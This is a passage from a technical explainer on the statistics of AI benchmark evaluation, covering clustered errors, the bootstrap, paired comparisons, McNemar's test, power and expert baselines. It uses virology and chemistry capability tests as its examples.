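For each group, the calculation adds up the questions' deviations from the average score and squares the total. It then adds the squares. Suppose the average score is 50%. If the model gets all four gel questions right, each deviation is 0.5, the total is 2 and the square is 4. Four unrelated questions would contribute 4 × 0.25, or 1. If the model gets two right and two wrong, the deviations cancel and the group contributes nothing. The standard error therefore grows when the model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, and stays about the same when it doesn't.

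Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, a factor of 3.05. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose by a factor of 1.88. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it rose by a factor of 1.10. He recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions, so readers can see how much independent material a test contains.

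If the groups are equal in size, a short formula predicts the inflation. Let $m$ be the number of items per group and $\rho$ the correlation between results in the same group, which is 0 if the grouping makes no difference and 1 if every group is entirely right or entirely wrong. The variance grows by the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose a hypothetical test has 600 items, 40 from each of 15 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between results on items from the same template. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1, or 4.9, so the naive standard error must be multiplied by the square root of 4.9, about 2.2. At a score of 50%, this raises the standard error from 2.0 points to 4.5. The effective sample size is 600 / 4.9, or about 122, which means the 600 items give about the same precision as 122 independent ones.

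An evaluator can replace $n$ in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size and scale the number of correct answers to keep the same score. Anglin found that a further correction helps when there are few groups, because 15 groups give only a rough estimate of how much groups differ. The correction multiplies the effective size by $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. For 15 groups, $t$ is 2.14 and the effective size falls to 102. The Wilson half-width is then 9.5 points, compared with 4.0 if the evaluator treats the 600 items as independent.

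The same method works for repeated runs, where an item's score is its average over the runs. That average can be a fraction, which the Wilson formula can't take directly. The effective size is $p(1-p)$ divided by the square of the standard error. The earlier example had 322 items with ten runs each, a score of 60% and a standard error of 2.3 points, which gives an effective size of about 460. The 3,220 answers therefore give about as much precision as one run on 460 items.

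Measured correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many versions of each school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. For software tasks from the same code repository, the median was only 0.034, but even that would widen the interval by half in groups of 40.

Qiu also drew sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems in different ways. With one problem from each of 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 99% of the time. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points and coverage fell to 51%, although the intervals looked just as narrow. Widening the intervals using a correlation measured on other problems raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. A developer whose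 test has few templates could similarly estimate the correlation from other tests built the same way, since a few templates give little information about how templates differ.

Questions in the same category don't always need a clustered standard error. Qiu sorted MATH-500, a mathematics test, by subject and difficulty and found a correlation of 0.40 within the categories. But when every simulated test had the same mix of categories, ordinary intervals covered the true value 99% of the time. So if a biology test would always have the same shares of genetics and virology questions, its standard error doesn't need to be clustered by subject. Clustering is needed when questions share a template or figure and a new version of the test would use different templates or figures.

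Clustered standard errors also rely on the Central Limit Theorem, so they need many groups to be accurate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, their coverage was too low on small tests. Only a Bayesian model had correct coverage at every test size. It gives each group its own accuracy, which varies around an overall accuracy. The simulated data came from the same kind of model, so real groups could fit it less well. Still, the model runs in a fraction of a second and is worth trying on a test with few groups.

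### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the spread of a score by building many imitation tests from the real results. For 322 items with ten runs each, the steps are:

1. Draw 322 items at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten results for each drawn item and calculate the average score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the ends of the 95% interval.

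Each draw must take a whole item, with all its answers, because a new version of the test would have new items. Drawing from the 3,220 single answers would again treat them as separate items and make the interval far too narrow.

Engineers at Indeed compared several resampling methods on simulated data with 200 items, five runs per item and a true accuracy of 70%. Resampling whole items gave 95.2% coverage. Resampling items and then the runs within each item gave 98.9%, with intervals about 30% wider than necessary, because this method counted the variation between runs about twice. Reducing each item to its most common answer gave 0% coverage, because the most common of five answers is right more often than a single answer and the intervals therefore estimated an accuracy above 70%.

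If items come in groups, the bootstrap must draw whole groups. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how AI models reason in games, reports group-based intervals with a median width 4.1 times that of Wilson intervals that ignored the grouping.

Drawing whole groups works poorly when there are few of them. Qiu found 85% coverage with ten templates. Anglin simulated 20 people who had each written about 30 texts. Drawing people with all their texts gave about 92% coverage, even with a small-sample correction, and also redrawing the texts within each person raised it to about 95%. That extra step made intervals too wide in the Indeed simulation, but with few groups it roughly offsets the low coverage.

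The bootstrap is also unreliable for short tests. If a model gets 33 of 33 right, every resampled test also scores 100%, so the interval has no width. For 31 of 33, the bootstrap gives about 85% to 100%, which is too high at both ends. Anglin proposes adding one right and one wrong answer to the results before resampling, which restored coverage to about 95% or more in simulations with independent items.

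For accuracy on a longer test, the bootstrap and the formula give almost identical intervals, so Miller is right that the bootstrap is usually unnecessary. The engineers at Indeed prefer it because the same code also works for measures without a simple formula. A biology developer who reports only accuracy has little need for the bootstrap.

### Guessing on multiple-choice items

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the items on a four-option test and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score is 40% plus a quarter of 60%, or 55%.

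For a single run, the basic formula already includes the within-item variance $W$, so the interval doesn't need to be widened for randomness in the guesses. Here $W$ is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1125, out of a total variance of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475.

Guessing makes the score on a four-option test a less precise measure of knowledge. When the share of items the model knows rises by one percentage point, the score rises by only 0.75 points, because the model would have guessed a quarter of those items correctly anyway. To estimate the share of items the model knows, an evaluator subtracts 0.25 from the score and divides by 0.75, which makes the interval a third wider. On 408 items, the number in the chemistry part of WMDP, a score of 55% has a half-width of 4.8 points, but the estimated 40% knowledge has a half-width of 6.4 points. If the same items required open answers that could not be guessed,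 the half-width for knowledge would be 4.8 points. The four-option test would need about 1.8 times as many items to match that precision.

The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, so the corrected score is only a rough estimate of what the model knows. Developers should publish the raw score and its interval even if they also report a corrected score.

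Repeated runs average out some of the luck. For models that answer immediately, Miller suggests a more direct method, which is to score each item by the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. In the example, this removes $W$ entirely and narrows the interval by 26%. It doesn't work for models that reason before answering, because the final probability depends on the reasoning in that run. It also can't help if a model always picks the same letter when it doesn't know the answer, because its luck is then the same on every run.

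Guessing is much less likely to succeed on multiple-response items. If a model flips a coin for each of an item's five statements, it gets all five right only about 3% of the time. A score in this format is therefore closer to a direct measure of knowledge, although the same Wilson formula applies.

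## Judging a small difference between two models

In SecureBio's multiple-response tests on VCT, OpenAI's o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, according to Reed and colleagues. If each model answered all 322 items once, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 40% for o1 and from about 39% to 49% for o3. The 95% interval for the 9-point gap runs from 1.5 to 16.5 points. It excludes zero, so the scores are fairly good evidence that o3 is better at this kind of question. Many readers would instead conclude that the gap could easily be luck, because the two models' intervals overlap slightly.

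### Why overlapping intervals mislead

A claim that one model beats another is a claim about the difference between their scores, so the interval has to be on the difference. If o1 and o3 were equally good, o1 would have to have been unlucky and o3 lucky on the same test. Two large errors in opposite directions are less likely than one, and for that reason independent errors combine through their squares:

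$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

The standard errors are 2.66 points for o1 and 2.77 for o3. Their squares add up to about 14.7. The square root of that is 3.84, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a half-width of 7.5 points for the 95% interval around the difference. The overlap check instead adds the two models' half-widths, 5.2 and 5.4, and so requires a gap of 10.6 points. Any gap between 7.5 and 10.6 points fails the overlap check even though the interval for the difference excludes zero.

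If two equally good models have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals will fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, so checking for overlap is far stricter than the 5% test most people think they are using. In one typical set of 10,000 simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals for two populations with the same mean overlapped 99.5% of the time. Intervals at the 84% level overlapped 95% of the time, which makes them a reasonable visual substitute for a 5% test. The 84% intervals for o1 (31% to 39%) and o3 (40% to 48%) don't overlap. But the substitute works only when the errors are independent and similar in size, and readers will probably mistake the bars for 95% intervals.

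Concluding that a difference isn't significant because two confidence intervals overlap is a common mistake outside AI too. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* includes it in a list of false interpretations credited to Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. But if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference would also be significant in a test at the 5% level, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* explains for household health surveys.

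Some readers instead check whether one model's score lies inside the other's interval. This has the opposite problem, because it suggests a difference too often. Even if the models were equally good, the second score would fall outside the interval about one time in six, just as a repeat score from the first model would.

### The items and runs behind the two scores

The interval of 1.5 to 16.5 points assumes 322 items and one run, but Reed and colleagues don't report the number of items or runs behind the 35% and 44% scores. If the scores came from a text-only subset of 101 items, like the one Meta used, the half-width would be 13.4 points and the interval would run from about −4 to 22. The scores would then be weak evidence of any difference.

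Repeated runs would narrow the interval. If a third of the variance comes from differences between runs, as in the earlier 322-item example, averaging ten runs reduces the half-width from 7.5 points to 6.3. SecureBio used all 322 questions and at least ten runs per model when it tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If it tested o1 and o3 the same way, the evidence for o3's lead is somewhat stronger than in the single-run calculation.

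The two models also need to have answered the same questions. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of some of the scores it publishes, and Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Opus 4's score on the rest was higher than the GPT-5.5 version's score, but it was based on few questions, and those may have been easier or harder than the ones it refused. A fair comparison uses only the questions that both models answered, or counts refusals as wrong for both.

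### Comparing the models item by item

Both models took the same test, but the calculation so far treats the scores as if each had answered its own random set of questions. A paired comparison accounts for the error that the two scores share. If the test happened to contain unusually hard questions, for example, both scores would be too low, and much of that error would cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

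For each item $i$, the difference $d_i$ is model A's result minus model B's. With one run, $d_i$ is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of the $d_i$ is the gap between the two scores, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of items. With several runs, each model's result on an item is its average over the runs.

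The gain from pairing follows from the rule for the variance of a difference, which is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results across items, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.5, the last term for o1 and o3 is 2 × 0.5 × 2.66 × 2.77, or about 7.4. Subtracting it from 14.7 leaves about 7.4, whose square root is 2.7. The half-width falls to 5.3 points, and the interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 14 points.

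Nobody has published the correlation between o1 and o3 on this test. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks, so 0.5 is a plausible guess. The table shows how the interval depends on the correlation.

| Correlation | Items on which the models disagree | Half-width (points) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | 48% | 7.5 | 1.5 to 16.5 |
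| 0.3 | 34% | 6.3 | 2.7 to 15.3 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.3 | 3.7 to 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 4.1 | 4.9 to 13.1 |

Pairing requires only keeping the results for each item. Miller recommends that developers publish the difference, its standard error, its interval and the correlation whenever a report compares models. If items share a passage or an image, the clustered formula from the previous section also applies, with the $d_i$ in place of the single results.

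Repeated runs help more when measuring a difference between two models than when measuring a single score. Pairing removes much of the variance from the choice of items, and most of the remaining variance comes from randomness in the models' answers, which more runs can average out. Wang estimates the effect on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, for typical pairs of models scoring around 50%. With one run and no pairing, a gap must reach 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

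Wang found the same pattern on many benchmarks, at the temperatures developers normally use. All the benchmarks graded answers for correctness, but the main examples were in coding and mathematics, so a virology test could behave differently. A developer can check this by running a biology test a few times and estimating both parts of the variance from the differences on each item.

### McNemar's test

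With one run per model, everything a paired comparison needs fits in a table of four counts. Suppose an old and a new model answer the same 100 items:

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New model right** | 45 | 17 |
| **New model wrong** | 7 | 31 |

The new model scored 62% and the old one 52%. They were both right or both wrong on 76 items, so those items don't show which model is better. On the other 24, called discordant items, only the new model was right on 17 and only the old model was right on 7. If the models were equally good, each discordant item would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be in 24 tosses of a fair coin.

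Let $b$ be the number of items only the new model got right and $c$ the number only the old model got right. The usual version of the test calculates

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Here $z$ is 10 divided by the square root of 24, or 2.04. The p-value is 0.041, meaning equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

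The same counts also give an interval. The paired standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which is 4.8 points in this example. The interval for the 10-point gap runs from 0.6 to 19.4 points. The unpaired formula gives −3.7 to 23.7, so an evaluator who ignored the pairing would miss the difference. The interval is more informative than the p-value, because it shows that the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 19 points.

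McNemar's test has several versions, which can disagree in borderline cases. Textbooks often recommend an "exact" version for small samples, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. For a split of 17 to 7, it gives a p-value of 0.064, which is no longer significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. A 5% test should wrongly report a difference at most 5% of the time. The exact version's error rate was never above 3.7%, so it was needlessly strict and missed real differences. The usual version's error rate was above 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never above 5.4%.

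Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Here that gives 0.043. Its error rate didn't exceed 5% in any scenario, and it detected real differences almost as often as the usual version. It can be calculated in a spreadsheet, so it's a good default for a short biology test.

The research-agent benchmark *DRBENCHER* (2026) reports McNemar p-values for every pair of six models on 268 questions, so readers can check which leads in the ranking are statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 20.1%, but its leads over Gemini Flash (18.4%) and Llama Maverick (17.9%) were not significant (p = 0.243 and p = 0.155). Its lead over GPT-5.2 (10.6%) was significant (p < 0.001).

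DRBENCHER ran each model three times and counted a question as right if at least two of the three answers were right. This gives each model a single right-or-wrong result per question, as McNemar's test requires, but the test then compares the models' majority results instead of their average accuracy. When each model has several runs, it's better to average its results on each question and use the general paired formula.

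### When both models score 59%

In OpenAI's own single-select test, o1 and o3 both scored 59%. A reader who saw only that result might conclude that o3 knew no more practical virology than o1.

According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, that test had 350 questions. At a score of 59%, each model's standard error is 2.6 points, and the unpaired half-width for the difference is 7.3 points, or 7.6 if the test had 322 questions. The result is therefore compatible with o3 being anywhere from about 7 points better than o1 to 7 points worse. With a correlation of 0.5, the range would still be about 5 points in each direction.

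The 95% intervals in OpenAI's system card don't solve this problem. OpenAI calculated them by resampling each model's attempts at the same questions, so they cover only the variation between runs. OpenAI also warns that they can be too narrow on very small tests.

SecureBio measured a 9-point gap and OpenAI measured none, but chance may not be the only reason their results differ. OpenAI used the single-select format and an early version of the test with slightly different questions. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have stopped distinguishing between strong models.

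That explanation is plausible, but chance could also account for much of the discrepancy. The two gaps have standard errors of about 3.8 and 3.7 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the gaps is 9 points with a half-width of 10.5 points, so it isn't significant. A significant difference in one test but not the other isn't enough to show that the format mattered. To find out, an evaluator would have to give both models the same questions in both formats and compare the results item by item.

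### No difference found is not the same as equal

When a developer writes that a new model "did not significantly outperform" its predecessor, the test may have had too few items to detect an improvement. With few enough items, almost any two models will show no statistically significant difference. This matters in safety reports, where the reassuring conclusion is usually that a new model is no more capable than the old one.

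To show that two models are about equal, the developer first has to choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST), uses one test to rule out that the new model is better by more than the margin and another to rule out that it is worse by more than that. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

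*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) plans this kind of test to check whether shrinking a model to save memory reduces its accuracy. It sets the margin at 2 percentage points in advance and rules out treating a failure to find a difference as evidence of equal accuracy.

By this standard, the two models that scored 59% count as equivalent only if a difference of 6.1 points would not matter, because the unpaired 90% interval for the difference extends 6.1 points either way. If the comparison is paired and the models' scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5, the smallest workable margin is 4.3 points. A developer who only needs to show that the new model isn't much better can ignore the lower end of the interval, but the upper end must still be below the margin.

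Showing that two models are equal usually takes more items than showing that they differ. Suppose two models are truly equal and disagree on 20% of items. To have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other, a developer would need about 4,300 items, while the biology part of WMDP has 1,273.

### How many items a comparison needs

Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate whether it has enough questions to detect a difference of a given size. The chance of detecting a real difference of that size is called the test's power, and evaluators conventionally aim for 80%.

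A gap is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short about half the time, so the power would be only 50%. Raising it to 80% takes a true difference that is another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. If the models disagree on a share $D$ of the items, the paired standard error is approximately $\sqrt{D/n}$ when the difference is small. The smallest detectable difference $\delta$ is therefore

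$$\delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

and the number of items needed to detect a difference of $\delta$ is

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times D}{\delta^2}$$

If two models disagree on 20% of items, detecting a 3-point difference requires about 1,740 items (7.85 × 0.20 / 0.03²). With 322 items, the smallest detectable difference is about 7 points. The table applies the formula to familiar test sizes and gives differences in percentage points.

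| Test | Items | Models disagree on 10% | On 20% | On 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | 108 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| VCT, original | 322 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

If two models disagree on 20% of the 33 public items in Cloning Scenarios, the formula gives 21.8 points. The gap between their scores can't be that large, because it can't exceed 20 points when they disagree on only 20% of the items. A test this short can detect only very large differences.

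The larger of two gaps is not always the stronger evidence, because the strength of the evidence also depends heavily on the disagreement rate. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of improving how models answer questions about videos. One kind of change altered only 2.5% to 7.5% of the results, and a 3.0-point gain from it was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another change that altered more results.

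*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items, the same number as VCT. Its top five systems disagree on an average of only 3.6% of items. Even so, the largest gap between them is 2.8 points, smaller than the 3.6 points the test can detect at the 1% significance level. For a single language, with about 26 items, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would need a gap of 34 points for the test to detect a difference. *PolyRoute* therefore doesn't rank systems by language, and a developer could likewise avoid ranking models by subtopic on a short biology test.

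With several runs, the variance of the item-level differences replaces $D$, and this variance gets smaller as the number of runs increases. Miller works through an example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. Going from one run of each model to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6, so after ten runs the evaluator needs more questions to detect much smaller differences.

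A test with low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. Suppose the true difference is 3 points, the models disagree on 20% of items and the test has 322 items. The standard error is 2.5 points, so a gap must reach 4.9 points to be significant, which happens only about 23% of the time. Any significant lead for the better model is therefore at least 1.6 times the true one. If developers highlight only significant improvements, the published gains will be too large on average.

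### Comparing many models on many tests

A model report may compare a new model with several older ones on half a dozen biology and chemistry tests. At the 5% significance level, each comparison of two equally good models has a 5% chance of showing a false difference. With 20 independent comparisons of such models, the chance of at least one is 64%. If 13 equally good models were compared on one test, about four of the 78 pairs would appear to differ.

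The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.005. The unpaired p-value for o1 and o3 is 0.019, which would fail. If the two models' scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5, the paired p-value is about 0.0009, which would pass.

Holm's correction gives the same protection against false differences as Bonferroni's and finds more real ones. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses it within each planned family of comparisons. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. With three comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.020 and 0.300, Holm's correction accepts two differences, while Bonferroni's accepts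 only one.

Both corrections reduce power. With ten comparisons and the Bonferroni correction, the smallest detectable difference on 322 items rises from 7.0 points to 9.1 if the models disagree on 20% of them. A developer can avoid most of this loss by naming one main comparison before the test, such as the new model against its predecessor on VCT, and labelling the rest as exploratory. If the developer picks the main comparison after seeing the scores, the correction should cover every comparison that could have been picked.

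ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalyses a study of 25 models on GSM-Symbolic, the mathematics test built from templates. The original study emphasised that most of the models did worse on the new versions of the problems than on the originals. In separate tests of each model at the 5% level, only four models' scores differed significantly between the new and original problems, and one of those four did better on the new versions. Chance alone would produce one or two significant differences among 25 models.

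However, many small differences in the same direction can be evidence even if none of them is significant alone. If a new model beat its predecessor on nine of ten unrelated tests, the p-value would be 0.02. But results are rarely unrelated. The 25 models included different sizes and versions of the same model, which tend to succeed and fail together. The reanalysis therefore selected seven models from different families and tested for an overall drop. The p-value was 0.047 using the largest model in each family and 0.078 using the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general decline. Biology tests have a similar problem. Several cover the same laboratory techniques, so a model that improves at one technique will improve on every test that covers it.

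### What a reader can do without item-level results

Most readers have only the two models' percentages and sometimes the number of items. With all three numbers, they can calculate the unpaired interval for the difference. If it excludes zero, the paired interval almost certainly would too, because strong models tend to miss the same items. If the unpaired interval includes zero, the paired interval might still exclude it.

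For a closer estimate, Wang gives a rule of thumb based on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. For two models with similar scores, this amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5. A reader can therefore apply the ordinary margin of error for one score to the gap between two. On the original VCT, that margin is about 5.5 points near a score of 50%. The rule also partly justifies the shortcut of checking whether one score lies inside the other's interval, which works reasonably well when both models answered the same items.

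With Anthropic's new software, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on VCT and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. If each model answered 322 items once, the unpaired half-width is 7.6 points and the rule of thumb gives about 5.4. Even with a correlation of 0.7, at the top of Anthropic's usual range, the half-width would be 4.2 points. The 4-point gap is smaller than all of these, so we can't tell from these scores which model is better.

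A published "±" can be too narrow for judging a small difference between two models. SecureBio gives the GPT-5.5 version's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. With 322 items, a margin that small can only come from variation between runs.

Sometimes the item-level results are available elsewhere. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. For a benchmark in the archive, a reader can calculate the paired interval directly, or at least see how often similar models disagree.

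Developers have good reasons to keep some biology questions secret, since publishing them could reveal hazardous details or let future models train on the answers. Readers can still make a paired comparison without seeing the questions. For two models with one run each, the developer can publish the number of items and the two counts $b$ and $c$, which let readers calculate the interval and run McNemar's test. With several runs, it is enough to publish the difference and its paired standard error.

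## Comparing a model with human experts or a risk threshold

For safety, whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability usually matters more than whether it beats its predecessor. Developers often define that level by comparison with experts. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for example, covers models that could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 is below this threshold. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, that assessment focuses on whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate their work.

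The usual reference point for a benchmark score is a human baseline, the score of a group of experts on the same or a similar test. Reed and colleagues call performance below expert level a natural threshold for ruling out risk. McCaslin and colleagues add that experts are a steadier reference than other models. If developers compare each new model only with the last one, each increase can look small even as performance reaches a worrying level.

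An expert score is also an estimate, often from a small group, so it needs its own interval.

### How precise an expert average is

A different group of experts would have had a different average. Suppose $m$ experts each answer $k$ questions, drawn separately for each expert. Let $p$ be the average accuracy of all such experts and $\sigma^2$ the variance of their true accuracies. Then

$$\text{variance of the expert average} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)-\sigma^2}{k}\right)$$

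Adding experts shrinks the whole expression, while adding questions per expert shrinks only the second part. The table shows the half-widths of 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points, for experts who average 22% and whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Experts | 5 questions each | 10 questions each | 50 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.7 | 11.6 | 8.2 |
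| 15 | 11.4 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| 40 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

If 40 experts answer 10 questions each, their 400 answers give a confidence interval with a half-width of 5.2 points, whereas 10 experts answering 50 questions each give 500 answers but a wider interval, with a half-width of 8.2 points. Treating those 500 answers as independent would give a half-width of 3.6 points, less than half the correct figure.

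The evaluator can divide the standard deviation of the experts' scores by $\sqrt{m}$ to get the standard error. As with 15 groups of items, the multiplier for 15 experts is 2.14 instead of 1.96.

SecureBio notes that experts often answer only a subset of a test. Some experts may get easier questions than others, which adds to the spread of their scores. The model's score on the full test also covers questions that many of the experts never saw. A better method is to score the model on each expert's subset and make a paired comparison, using experts rather than questions as the unit of analysis.

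### The expert baseline for VCT

Experts averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each virologist answered a subset of questions tailored to their stated areas of expertise. They would probably have scored lower on virology questions in general, so comparing their average with a model's score on the whole test favours the experts, if anything.

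*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reports that the experts had not written or reviewed the questions they answered. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). With more time or a colleague's help, the experts might have scored higher. Many benchmarks omit these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images and found that 49 included a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit.

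In its account, SecureBio reports that 68 experts contributed questions but doesn't report how many took the test for the baseline. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that GPT-4o beat 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 67% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked in the 75th percentile. If these are rounded percentages of the experts each model beat, the baseline group had at least 36 experts.

That is enough to estimate how wrong the baseline could be. For scores that average 22.1%, the standard deviation can't exceed about 41.5 points, which would happen only if some experts got everything right and the rest got everything wrong. Even then, the confidence interval for 36 experts would have a half-width of 14 points. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that OpenAI model about 54% on VCT, 32 points above the experts. With 322 items, the interval for this lead runs from about 17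 to 47 points even in the worst case, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

A model's rank among the experts is much less certain. SecureBio reports that o3 beat 94% of the virologists on matched questions. If that means 34 of 36 virologists, the Wilson interval runs from 82% to 98%. A claim that a model beats nearly all experts can therefore depend on the scores of two or three people.

### Wide gaps and close ones

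Reflection AI compared 13 models with an expert reference score of 31% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The lowest-scoring model got 48.3%, 17 points above the experts. On 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for that model's score is ±9.8 points, so the interval for the expert score would have to be wider than ±14 points for chance to explain the difference.

On SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 items, the lowest-scoring model got 43.2% and the expert reference was 33%. This 10-point lead is significant only if the confidence interval for the expert reference has a half-width below about 7.5 points. A baseline of 15 experts answering 10 questions each would probably be too small to show that the lead is significant.

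In an even closer comparison, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite o3's 78% on ProtocolQA next to an expert average of 79%. With 108 items, the 95% confidence interval for o3's score is ±7.8 points, so o3 could be several points better or worse than the experts even if their average were exact.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices, and reported that novices with AI models outperformed experts on three of four benchmarks. On VCT, these novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. Two participants worked on each of 60 questions. Even if all 120 answers were independent and came from novices with AI help, the novices' score would have a margin of error of 8 points, which is more than their 5.5-point lead. The evidence that AI help improved the novices' scores is much stronger than the evidence that it made them better than the experts on VCT.

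McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard contains an invented example that shows how to work such a case. A model scores 47.3%, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Fifteen experts, who all take the full test, average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The half-widths are 5.2 and 10.3 points. Combining them by the square-root rule for differences gives

$$\sqrt{5.2^2 + 10.3^2} = 11.5$$

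The experts' lead is 14.7 points, with an interval from about 3 to 26. The separate intervals for the model and the experts overlap slightly, but the interval for the lead excludes zero, so the model is probably below expert level on this test, though possibly only slightly.

The experts account for 80% of the variance in this difference. Even if the developer ran the model until its score had no error, the interval would still run from 4 to 25 points. Doubling the number of experts to 30 would narrow it to about 6 to 24.

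The invented model score comes from 10 runs with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, which gives almost exactly the stated half-width. The model's interval therefore seems to cover only variation between runs, so the comparison applies only to this set of questions.

Google DeepMind's model report for Gemini 2.5 Pro charted the model's scores on six tests against those of earlier Gemini models, but not against experts' scores. Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with expert scores from other publications. The model scored above the experts on three tests and was "plausibly within the margin of error" on the other three. The original chart showed that Gemini had improved, but not that it had reached roughly expert level.

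In one of the six comparisons, on an early version of VCT, the experts took the harder multiple-response format, while Gemini had to pick only one answer per question. OpenAI's o3 scored 15 points lower in the multiple-response format than in the single-answer format, though the questions differed slightly. A gap that large could make a model look much better than experts of equal ability, and no confidence interval can correct for it.

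### Ruling a capability out

A developer may instead set a threshold, such as 50%, and treat a model that scores below it as lacking the capability. A model can score below the threshold by luck, so the developer can rule out the capability only if the upper bound of the confidence interval is also below the threshold. The developer can conclude that the model exceeds the threshold only if the lower bound is above it. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the result is inconclusive.

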